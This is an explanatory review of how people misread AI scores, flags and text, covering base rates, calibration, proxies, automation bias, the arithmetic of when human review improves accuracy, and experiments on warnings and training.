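# Preventing the misreading of AI outputs through training, capacity building and sceptical human review

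## What misreading an AI output means

Many organisations now give the output of an AI system to the person making a decision. A benefits officer sees a fraud flag beside a claim, a judge sees a risk score beside a defendant's name, and a lawyer gets a draft brief with citations. An output is any score, flag, ranking, match, recommendation or text that such a system gives to a decision-maker. The reviewer is the person who must judge the output before it takes effect. Human oversight is the arrangement that lets people check, correct or stop a system's outputs.

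That arrangement depends on the reviewer knowing what the output means. Misreading, also called outcome misinterpretation, is taking an output to mean something it does not, or to be more certain than it is.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) call this problem "interpretation bias". They use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard, and trace it to five sources: the training data, the information an algorithm uses or leaves out, the processing itself, use outside the intended setting, and interpretation. Interpretation bias is a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs, and it can arise even when people use the system as its makers intended. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that gives each person a "surveillance value". The number could express uncertainty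 about who the person is, the probability that the person is doing something suspicious right now, or a resemblance to past offenders in a database, and whoever directs the cameras needs to know which. They think "user error" is too simple a name for this problem, since developers can rarely specify what an output means in every context.

The idea of a mismatch between an AI output and a user's question is slightly wider than misreading. If a caseworker knows that a score does not answer her question and puts it aside, the mismatch is still there, but she has not misread the score.

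### Right scores, wrong readings

People can misread an AI output even when it is correct. Suppose a court's software correctly places a defendant in the eighth decile of a reference group, and the judge takes the 8 to mean an 80% chance of a new crime. More accurate software would not correct the judge's mistake. Reviewers also accept wrong outputs without misreading them. For example, a reviewer may understand that a flag is a rough signal and look into the case, but still accept a wrong flag because the file contained too little information.

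Barot (2024) divides the reviewer's job along the same line in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the research laboratory of the French data protection authority. The reviewer has to understand the output, which for a score includes knowing its scale and critical thresholds, and then evaluate it by deciding whether to accept it in the case at hand. Barot notes that even someone who understands the number can be unable to evaluate it, because contesting a score would in most cases require redoing the inference behind it.

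An auditor can check whether a 15% fraud score is well calibrated by seeing whether about 15 in every 100 claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent. A single fraudulent claim does not prove the score wrong. NACDL, the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, pointed out in a 2020 report on criminal justice tools that a tool may rank people well and still be badly calibrated. It also warned that a "validated" tool may only have performed better than chance, so a judge who takes "validated" to mean "accurate" has misread the label.

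### Ignoring the base rate

The base rate is how common something is among the cases being examined. Suppose an agency has 10,000 benefit claims, 100 of them fraudulent. Its tool flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. It therefore classifies 9,495 claims correctly, or roughly 95%, but only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, fall on fraudulent claims. An officer who knows the 95% figure and sees a flag may well conclude that the claim is 95% likely to be fraudulent.

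Even a tool that is working properly can produce this result, because honest claims are so numerous that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more than five times as many flags as the frauds do. A flag still raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 15%, which may be a good reason to telephone the claimant but is a poor reason to stop the payment. The 95% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 9,900 claims, or 99%.

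Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. Multiply the base rate by the share of frauds that the tool flags, then divide by the share of all claims that it flags:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The base rate might instead be 50% if investigators sent the tool only claims they already suspected. About 95% of its flags would then be right, provided it caught frauds and wrongly flagged honest claims at the same rates as before. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gets almost the same numbers for an imaginary detector of AI-written essays. At a base rate of 1%, 95 of the detector's 590 flags (16%) are right, compared with 95% of its flags at a base rate of 50%.

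Medical software raises the same difficulty. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* (2026) discusses a system that estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, from a heart trace with a normal rhythm. A positive result means a risk of about 1.9% in a population where 0.5% of patients have the disorder, but about 26% where 8.4% have it. The article warns that a doctor may read a 50-year-old's 2% risk as "beginning atrial fibrillation" and order further tests, some of them invasive.

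Professional training does not reliably protect people from this error. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul. In one question, they gave the physicians the accuracy of a hypothetical test and the prevalence of the disease, and asked for the chance of disease after a positive result. The correct answer was 2%, but the median answer was 95%. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems and asked how sure they were of each answer. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong, and on average the confident wrong answers outweighed the confident right ones. Physicians did not score significantly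 better than students, although specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones.

These were exercises with medical tests, not observations of people using AI systems at work. The second sample was small, and Ataç and colleagues acknowledge that technical wording may have confused their respondents. Still, the same arithmetic applies to a fraud flag, and an officer will often have less information than those physicians, who were given the prevalence.

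Psychologists knew about base-rate neglect long before anyone used fraud software. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015) traces the research to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who concluded that man is "not Bayesian at all". But in 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed that people reason better from counts than from percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) applies this result to mammograms, where 10 women in 1,000 with cancer is easier to work with than a prevalence of 1%. Hefter and colleagues caution that counts do not remove the error for everyone.

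### Other kinds of misreading

Some readers mistake a rank for a probability. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) reports that when researchers showed people in Los Angeles County mock screens for a wildfire-risk app, one participant asked, "What does '72/100 High Risk' really mean?" The 72 could be a probability, a position among other houses or a sum of points. When asked how they would like to see the score, 53.3% of participants chose a colour band, which gives even less information, and 26.7% chose a number.

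Many US criminal justice agencies use COMPAS, a risk assessment made by Northpointe. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a score gives a person's position, in tenths, within a comparison group of offenders. A 4 means that 60% of the group look riskier and 30% less risky, and 8 to 10 count as "high (above average)". An 8 does not show how many people with that score go on to offend. Each agency also picks its own comparison group, so the same person could score differently elsewhere. The ranking can still be informative. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, tested the recidivism score on 16,303 probationers and found that rearrest became more common with each step up the scale.

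Risk labels are more misleading when the outcome is rare. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of criminal justice risk tools, gives the example of a 4.9% rate of failure to appear in court. Even if a tool ranked everyone perfectly, slightly more than half of the people in the "high-risk" top tenth would still appear. Labels can also omit the period a prediction covers. Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, labels a score of 5 "Moderate-High". In the test sample that NACDL reproduces, 33% of people with that score reoffended within five years and 40% within fifteen.

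People also misread an output when they mistake a proxy for what it stands for. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers train and test their tools on something they can count. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, with new criminal charges over two years, because the tool's creators had used that benchmark. A charge depends on what police and prosecutors do as well as on what the person did. Some tools use even broader measures. NACDL found one that counts traffic stops as failures and others that count breaches of supervision rules, which is probably not what a judge understands by "recidivism". In health care, a model may predict what a patient will cost. If a hospital reads that prediction as how much care the patient needs, a sick person who rarely manages to see a doctor will look healthy. *From Algorithm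 to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, has them ask what a model predicted and how its developers defined the label.

Essay detectors show how a proxy can fail in practice. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all of them human work. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. The researchers then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and the rate fell to 11.6%. Several early detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language tend to write predictably. The detectors had measured something real about the essays, but it was not authorship. (These were the detectors of 2023, and Schnell does not assume that current ones behave the same way.)

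People also mistake predictors for causes. Danks and London give the example of regression, the standard statistical method for relating an outcome to other variables, which gives weight to anything associated with the outcome, including its effects. People can make the same mistake with newer explanation methods. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Extracellular Vesicle Platforms for Diagnosis and Treatment* (2026), a review of kidney disease research, warns that a feature's importance to a model is not evidence of biological cause. Similarly, if the fraud tool gives weight to a recent change of address, that does not show that moving house causes fraud.

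A related mistake is to read a prediction as advice to act. A forecast that a student will drop out does not show whether anything the school could do would help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two education programmes. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested weak or no effects on students. A randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme used the data, found graduation rates 7 percentage points higher. The comparison is loose, since the schools, students and methods all differed, but it illustrates that a school can know who is at risk without knowing what would help them.

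A missing flag can mislead as much as a flag. In the benefits example, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so a missing flag is close to an all-clear. It is much weaker evidence in an outside evaluation, cited by Liu and colleagues, of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is widely used in hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all inpatients. A patient among the other 82% was still about four fifths as likely to have sepsis as the average inpatient (0.67 ÷ 0.82), so a nurse would have learned very little from the lack of an alert. By contrast, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis of software that looks for bleeding in the skull, puts the share of unflagged scans that do contain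 a bleed below 2% in typical emergency departments. How much a reviewer can rely on a missing flag therefore depends on the tool and on the patients.

Readers of AI-generated text commonly take fluency as a sign that the content has been verified. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models present invented content in the same confident prose as accurate content, often with citations and a tidy structure, so that readers mistake polish for reliability. Its examples include a court brief with six citations to cases that do not exist. According to Barot, an invented name or fact inside an otherwise coherent passage does not look absurd, so even discarding obvious errors becomes hard. Many users also defer to risk scores because the scores look mathematically precise, according to *AI-driven high-risk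 pregnancy prediction* (2026).

### Relying too much and too little

Misreading concerns what a person believes about an output, which is separate from what they then do. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Psychologists first studied it in pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic systems. A reviewer can show automation bias without misreading anything. For example, an officer who knows that only 15% of flags are right may still accept one without checking it at the end of a long day.

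Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. They also distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. People may rely on a system to save time even if they do not much trust it.

Misreading an AI output can lead people to trust it too little as well as too much. Barot describes a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes in which decision-makers mostly ignored reliable marketing forecasts, and tended to make them worse when they did adjust them. According to Barot, they ignored the forecasts because they could not interpret the figures. A remedy that only made them warier would not have helped.

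To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used a method from Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judge a case, see the system's advice, and then judge again. Only cases where the first judgment and the advice differ are informative, because when they agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. The 46 online participants had to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. When the system had learned from data with too many dengue cases, participants were worse at adjusting their reliance to whether the advice was right. The sample was small and the participants were lay people, so the study is better evidence for the method than for any particular effect size.

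Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. The error-catching rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. In the earlier example of 585 fraud flags, 495 were wrong and 90 were right. An officer who tosses a coin over each flag will reject about half of the wrong ones and about half of the right ones. This officer is willing to reject flags but has no discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. An officer who rejects 396 of the wrong flags and 9 of the right ones does have discrimination, with an error-catching rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10%. Of the 180 flags remaining after this officer's review, 81 (45%) are right.

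Both rates are hard to observe in ordinary work because nobody knows in advance which flags are wrong. A tester can get around this with a seeded error, a known wrong output placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it.

### Three remedies and what they assume

Ibrahim and colleagues name several causes of overreliance, each of which suggests its own remedy. They say that users know too little about where systems go wrong and lack the time or resources to check, and that smooth interfaces, or organisations that treat the system as an authority, make checking seem unnecessary.

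Training aims to build AI literacy, which means enough knowledge of a system's workings and failures to use and judge its outputs. It assumes that the reader lacks this knowledge, which looks plausible for base rates, given the answers from Istanbul. Yet doctors are taught these concepts in medical school, and Hefter and colleagues note that a confident misconception is harder to correct through teaching than a gap in knowledge. After a course, officers might also be able to recite the 15% but be no better at picking out the 90 real frauds.

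Capacity building assumes that an organisation lacks the means to check AI outputs, and gives it the skills, time, authority, records and feedback to do so. Checking 585 flags at half an hour each takes more than 290 hours, and better literacy does not provide that time. Records matter as much as time, because an officer can work out that 15% of flags are right only if somebody has followed up past flags and counted the correct ones. Similarly, Ataç and colleagues report that the physicians in Istanbul usually did not have up-to-date prevalence figures for major diseases.

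Structured scepticism is doubt that the procedure itself requires, for example by having the reviewer judge the case before seeing the output. It assumes that review procedures otherwise make acceptance likely, so that even a knowledgeable reviewer with enough time will tend to click "approve". Danks and London offer an early version of the idea, in which the user of an algorithm compensates for a bias its designers cannot remove by not acting on the output alone. However, required doubt may fall on right and wrong outputs alike. An officer told to be suspicious may reject more of the 495 false flags but also more of the 90 true ones, and the agency would then rely on the system too little instead of too much.

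## When a doubting reviewer improves on the tool

A reviewer who doubts an AI system's outputs will correct some of its mistakes but also overturn some of its right answers. Review is worthwhile only if the corrections outweigh the new errors, and for a yes-or-no decision a short formula shows when they do.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are right. After review, *p*(1 − *f*) of all outputs are still right, where *f* is the false rejection rate. The reviewer also rejects (1 − *p*)*d* that were wrong, where *d* is the error-catching rate. With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one always gives the right one. Accuracy after review is therefore

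*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Without review, accuracy is *p*. Review improves accuracy only when (1 − *p*)*d* is greater than *pf*. If a tool is right nine times for every time it is wrong, its reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one.

The benefit-claims tool classifies 9,495 of 10,000 claims correctly. Suppose an officer reviewing its outputs catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. If she reviews every claim, she corrects 303 of the tool's 505 mistakes but overturns about 475 of its correct answers, so accuracy falls from about 95% to 93%. If she reviews only the 585 claims the tool flags, she clears 297 of the 495 honest claimants and lets through four or five of the 90 frauds. The share of flagged claims judged correctly rises from 15% to 65%, and accuracy across all 10,000 claims rises to about 98%.

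The officer is equally skilled in both cases. She is 12 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. Across the full set of claims, the tool is right almost 19 times for every mistake, so she would reject more right outputs than wrong ones. Among the flags, the tool is wrong far more often than it is right, so she would correct many more outputs than she spoiled. She would improve any set of outputs of which fewer than about 92% were right. Nearly all the harm in the full review comes from the 9,415 unflagged claims, where she would find six missed frauds and wrongly suspect about 470 honest people.

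The example assumes that her two rates stay the same in both piles. In practice a fraud that the tool missed may look much like an honest claim, which would make reviewing the unflagged pile even less worthwhile. (A small random sample of it would still be useful, because otherwise the agency can't learn how many frauds the tool misses.)

*Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) reports a fairly consistent finding that a person with a decision aid does no better than the person or the aid alone, whichever is better. A reviewer will therefore find it hard to improve on a good tool.

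### Discrimination and suspicion

An officer who rejected all 585 flags without reading them would be right about 495, or 85%, compared with 65% for the careful officer, but would let through all 90 frauds. A rise in accuracy after review is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad.

Signal detection theory, a model of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight, where the signal is evidence that a system is going wrong. In the model, each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reviewer rejects anything that looks worse than a certain threshold. If the impressions from right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres is

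*d′* = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations. *d′* (pronounced "d-prime", different from the error-catching rate *d*) measures discrimination. It is about 1.9 for the careful officer and zero for one who tosses a coin.

Suppose a manager tells the careful officer to be more suspicious, and she lowers her threshold for rejecting outputs until she catches 80% of the wrong ones. She is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so her false rejection rate rises from 5% to about 15%, and reviewing every claim now brings accuracy down to 85%. Suppose instead that the agency gives her payroll records, and she catches 80% of wrong outputs while still rejecting only 5% of right ones. Her discrimination has improved to a *d′* of about 2.5, but reviewing every claim would still leave accuracy at 94%, slightly below the tool's own.

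Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, fitted this kind of model to more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. The AI's answer differed from the person's own in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% is weak evidence of healthy scepticism, because people mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI advised. Together, the two rates imply a *d′* of only about 0.4.

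The AI was right in roughly 62% of those disagreements. Based on the averages Berger and colleagues report, people ended up right in a little over half of them, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice. The advice still helped them, since they would have been right in only 38% without it.

The remedy depends on whether the problem is people's readiness to reject advice or their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell good advice from bad. In one of the datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, against 87% for the AI, so accepting more of its advice would have helped them. In another, people and the AI were both good at judging whether book reviews were positive (88% and 84%), and people were already about as ready to accept advice as to reject it. Their room for improvement was in discrimination, so a course or warning that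 changed only their readiness to reject advice would have helped little.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the example of two forensic analysts whose AI systems lead them to different decision strategies. As its title suggests, judging such systems by overall performance alone can leave bias hidden.

### Unequal mistakes and more than two options

The accuracy formula counts every mistake equally. By that measure the agency should ignore its tool, since approving every claim would be right 99% of the time. Most agencies would reject this because they consider paying a fraudulent claim worse than briefly delaying an honest one. Others might worry more that the delay would leave a family without money for food.

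Multiplying each side of the condition by what is at stake accounts for how bad each kind of error is. Compared with letting every flag stop a payment, the careful officer's review spares 297 honest claimants and lets through 4.5 more frauds on average, so it is worthwhile unless a missed fraud is more than 66 times as bad as a wrongly stopped payment. Compared with ignoring the flags, it stops 85.5 frauds but also wrongly stops 198 payments, which is worthwhile if a missed fraud is more than about 2.3 times as bad. Between those limits, her review is better than both alternatives, not counting the time it takes.

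Costs also determine how suspicious a reviewer should be. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best threshold from the base rate, how well the reviewer can tell cases apart, and the ratio of costs to benefits. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that a person working with a yes-or-no system should use two thresholds, one for cases with an alert and one for cases without.

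In the benefits example, honest claims outnumber frauds by 5.5 to 1 among the flagged claims and by about 940 to 1 among the rest. If stopping an honest payment were as bad as missing a fraud, the officer should stop a flagged payment only on further evidence at least 5.5 times as likely to turn up in a fraud as in an honest claim. For an unflagged payment, the evidence would have to be about 940 times as likely. If missing a fraud were five times as bad, both figures would fall by a factor of five. An instruction to "be sceptical" doesn't specify which claims to doubt or how much evidence to ask for.

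Decisions with more than two options need another term. An editor who realises that an AI system has attributed a photograph to the wrong photographer still has to find the right one. If *r* is the chance that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output then finds the right answer, accuracy after review becomes

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*dr*

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an extreme example. An AI system sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10% of the time. Avery and Blake can both always tell whether it is right, but working alone Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. They accept the AI's right answers and solve the other cases themselves, so Avery ends up right in 82% of cases and Blake in 55%. Although both judge the AI perfectly, they end up 27 points apart because they differ in knowledge of the subject. Training someone to spot bad outputs therefore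 does not replace training them in the work itself, although spotting an error can still be valuable if the reviewer can leave the question open.

### Why reviewers skip the check

So far *d* and *f* have been treated as fixed, but they also depend on how much effort the officer puts in. At half an hour a claim, reviewing all 10,000 would take her about 16 hours for each mistake corrected, while reviewing only the flagged claims would take about one hour. An officer who stops looking closely at unflagged claims may simply have noticed how rarely a close look leads to a correction.

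In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking the AI's output or doing the task themselves against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if reading it is much easier than doing the task.

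Five studies tested the idea with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to what people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which measured 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, and accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis.

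The form of the explanation mattered too. When the same route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), it helped no more than the suggestion alone. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

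The task has four exits to make real overreliance easier to measure. Someone guessing at random would accept half of all wrong outputs in a yes-or-no task, but only 25% with four exits.

Mazes are a favourable case, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. The stakes were low, the explanations were always faithful, and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld go further, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. A reader can verify Einstein's birthplace from a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, but highlighted words of praise in a film review don't show that the review is favourable, because the critic may have gone on to call the film terrible. Similarly, an officer can check a wage record that contradicts a claim, but if she is given only a list of the factors that raised a fraud score, she still has to do the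 whole investigation.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 experimental tasks. The explanation allowed verification in only five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three other tasks, but people did equally well there when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining 21, the pair did not beat the better partner. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, with the results in front of them. A stricter test would classify the explanations before the results were known.

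Some outputs cannot be verified when the decision has to be made, however much effort the reviewer spends. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. No reviewer could tell from the file which is which. Judging the reviewer by what happened later would be unfair, so Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI.

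The account based on effort also helps to separate suspicion from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that forced people to think harder, such as a wait before the AI's explanation appeared. People then accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that such measures work by making it harder to rely on the AI. If so, the measures give people a reason to accept fewer answers without helping them find mistakes, whereas making answers easier to check does help.

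### Too little weight on the AI, and too little effort

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people respond to an AI system at different levels of confidence. In the first stage, 1,501 US participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw an estimate of the percentage chance that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. These estimates were well calibrated, and participants learned this in training. They could search the web, and accurate answers earned them more money.

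Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI, because review had two opposite effects that largely cancelled out. When the AI put the chance of truth at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% they would have achieved by following it. When it gave a figure below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it, because they overruled it too often in the cases where it was most likely to be right.

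Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. The two findings seem to conflict at first, since people who trust the AI enough to stop checking should also follow it.

This is because effort determines how good a person's own evidence is, while under-response means giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and a participant glances at it and thinks it sounds false. If such hunches are right 60% of the time, the statement is still about 86% likely to be true. But if she treats her hunch as 95% reliable, she will put the chance at 32% and answer "false", having both checked too little and given the AI too little weight.

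Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in their data. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. They estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting them to stop underweighting the AI would add only 0.1. The reduced effort did little harm by comparison. These estimates depend on a model of how people combine evidence, and Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis. The overconfidence result also differs from that of an earlier study by Agarwal and others, in which professional radiologists gave an AI too little weight but were not overconfident in themselves.

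A second stage tested a remedy in which the AI alone decided the cases where its confidence was high and people judged the rest. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people judged every statement with the AI's percentage in view. The split also beat the AI working alone. As with the benefits officer, the gain came from people reviewing only the outputs that were likely to be wrong.

Better models leave less for people to correct. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and web access, the AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its percentages and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. If people decided only the uncertain cases, about 14% of the total, it would be 86.7%. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people would respond to the new model's percentages as they did to the old one's, which nobody has tested.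 They also checked 20 of the model's apparent mistakes by hand and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key.

A blanket warning that "AI can make mistakes" therefore looks doubtful. Agarwal and colleagues did not test warnings, but their participants already overruled the AI too often when it was confident. A warning that lowered their trust further without making them check more would have raised *f* where *p* was highest. The radiologists, who already gave the AI too little weight, would have benefited even less. Such a warning makes more sense where people accept outputs too readily, as many did in the hardest mazes, but even there it does not make the maze easier to check. The fact-checkers might have gained more from learning how often their own confident answers were wrong, and from a prompt to search the web when the AI was unsure.

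## Experiments on teaching and warnings

Lessons and warnings are fairly easy to test. Researchers give one to half of a group, show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, and count how often each half accepts the wrong ones. The participants are usually students or online volunteers, and the AI is often a simulation whose mistakes the researchers have chosen. Doctors and officials know more about their cases and have more at stake, so the results may not apply to them.

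### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked people to play clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture showed a tissue sample of dark and light cells, and the more common colour decided whether the sample was positive or negative. A simulated AI displayed its own answer above the picture. It classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly and the other 10, which all had the same 60:40 split of colours, incorrectly. Anyone who looked carefully could see these mistakes, so the task mostly tests whether people check the picture for themselves.

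The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about accuracy. In the second experiment, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can give biased or wrong advice. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI. After the 60 samples, everyone classified 25 more without AI advice.

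The table gives the share of 60:40 samples that each group got wrong. "AI wrong" covers samples that the AI misjudged, and "AI right" covers samples with the opposite split, which it judged correctly. "AI off" covers samples like the misjudged ones, after participants had started working without the AI.

| Experiment and group | AI wrong | AI right | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told 20% of advice is wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
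| 1: told 80% of advice is correct | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The direct comparison does not support this, because the difference between those two groups (13% and 20%) was not statistically significant. Only the students who read about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the samples with AI advice. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, which found that people accepted less advice when they knew how accurate the AI was, however this was phrased. Giving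 people a figure may therefore matter more than its wording.

The second experiment is the best evidence for warnings. Participants who read the warning caught about 83% of the AI's errors, compared with 70% without the warning, and they were no more likely to make mistakes on the close samples where the AI was right. Across all 60 samples, mistakes fell from about 6% to 4%.

The AI gave five right answers for every wrong one, so a gain of 12.5 percentage points in catching errors is worthwhile if the false rejection rate rises by less than 2.5 points. The benefits tool gives almost 19 right answers for every wrong one. If the same warning worked equally well on an officer reviewing all 10,000 claims, a rise of 0.7 points in her false rejection rate would cancel the gain. An experiment with 200 people would probably not detect such a small rise.

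When Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment, the same warning made little difference while the AI was giving advice. The warned group accepted 32% of the wrong answers and the unwarned group 35%. Averaged over both experiments, the rates were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The warning may well have some effect, but an agency could not rely on it.

The third experiment also measured how the AI affected people's accuracy. The AI reduced mistakes on the close samples it judged correctly, but its bad advice did more harm. Over all 60 samples, participants with the AI got about 6% wrong, against 3% for those without it. Those with the AI still did much better than the AI alone, which misjudged one sample in six, so an organisation that compared its reviewers only with the tool would think the arrangement a success.

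People can know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still fail to recognise individual errors, so not knowing the error rate does not explain these results. In the first experiment, the uninformed students accepted the most wrong answers, yet they estimated the error rate more accurately than either informed group. They guessed afterwards that 22% of the advice had been wrong, and the true figure was 17%. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people in each AI group said they had noticed errors.

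Vicente and Matute describe an earlier study by Vered and colleagues in which warnings failed altogether. Participants still followed the AI's incorrect advice, even though they knew about its limitations and possible sources of error and knew that they could contradict it. Vicente and Matute cannot say which difference between the tasks explains the conflicting results. One possible explanation is the effort of checking, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, since a person can compare two colours at a glance.

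### Errors that outlast the AI

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave the tissue task to 86 first-year and third-year medical students. Half had an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample, and half worked alone. Nobody received feedback on their answers. When both groups then classified new samples without help, the students who had used the AI made more mistakes on the type it had misjudged.

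These students first practised the rule on 12 samples, and the researchers would have excluded anyone who could not apply it, so the students knew how to do the task before the AI misled them. If they had been learning to read real scans, with no simple rule to fall back on, they would have found it harder to notice that they had picked up a bad habit.

Warnings may give people some protection against repeating an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people who had read the warning made about half as many of the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone as people who had not. The third experiment's result is less clear. The warned group's error rate (15%) did not differ significantly from that of people who had never used the AI (6%), which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that the warning worked. But it did not differ significantly from the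 unwarned group's rate (24%) either, so the result is about equally consistent with the warning having had no effect.

The warning also did not stop the bias from spreading to new cases. Some of the later samples had exactly as many dark cells as light ones, so neither answer was correct. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI tended to classify these samples in the direction of its earlier mistakes, more than people who had not used it. In the first two experiments, informed and uninformed participants did not differ significantly on these samples.

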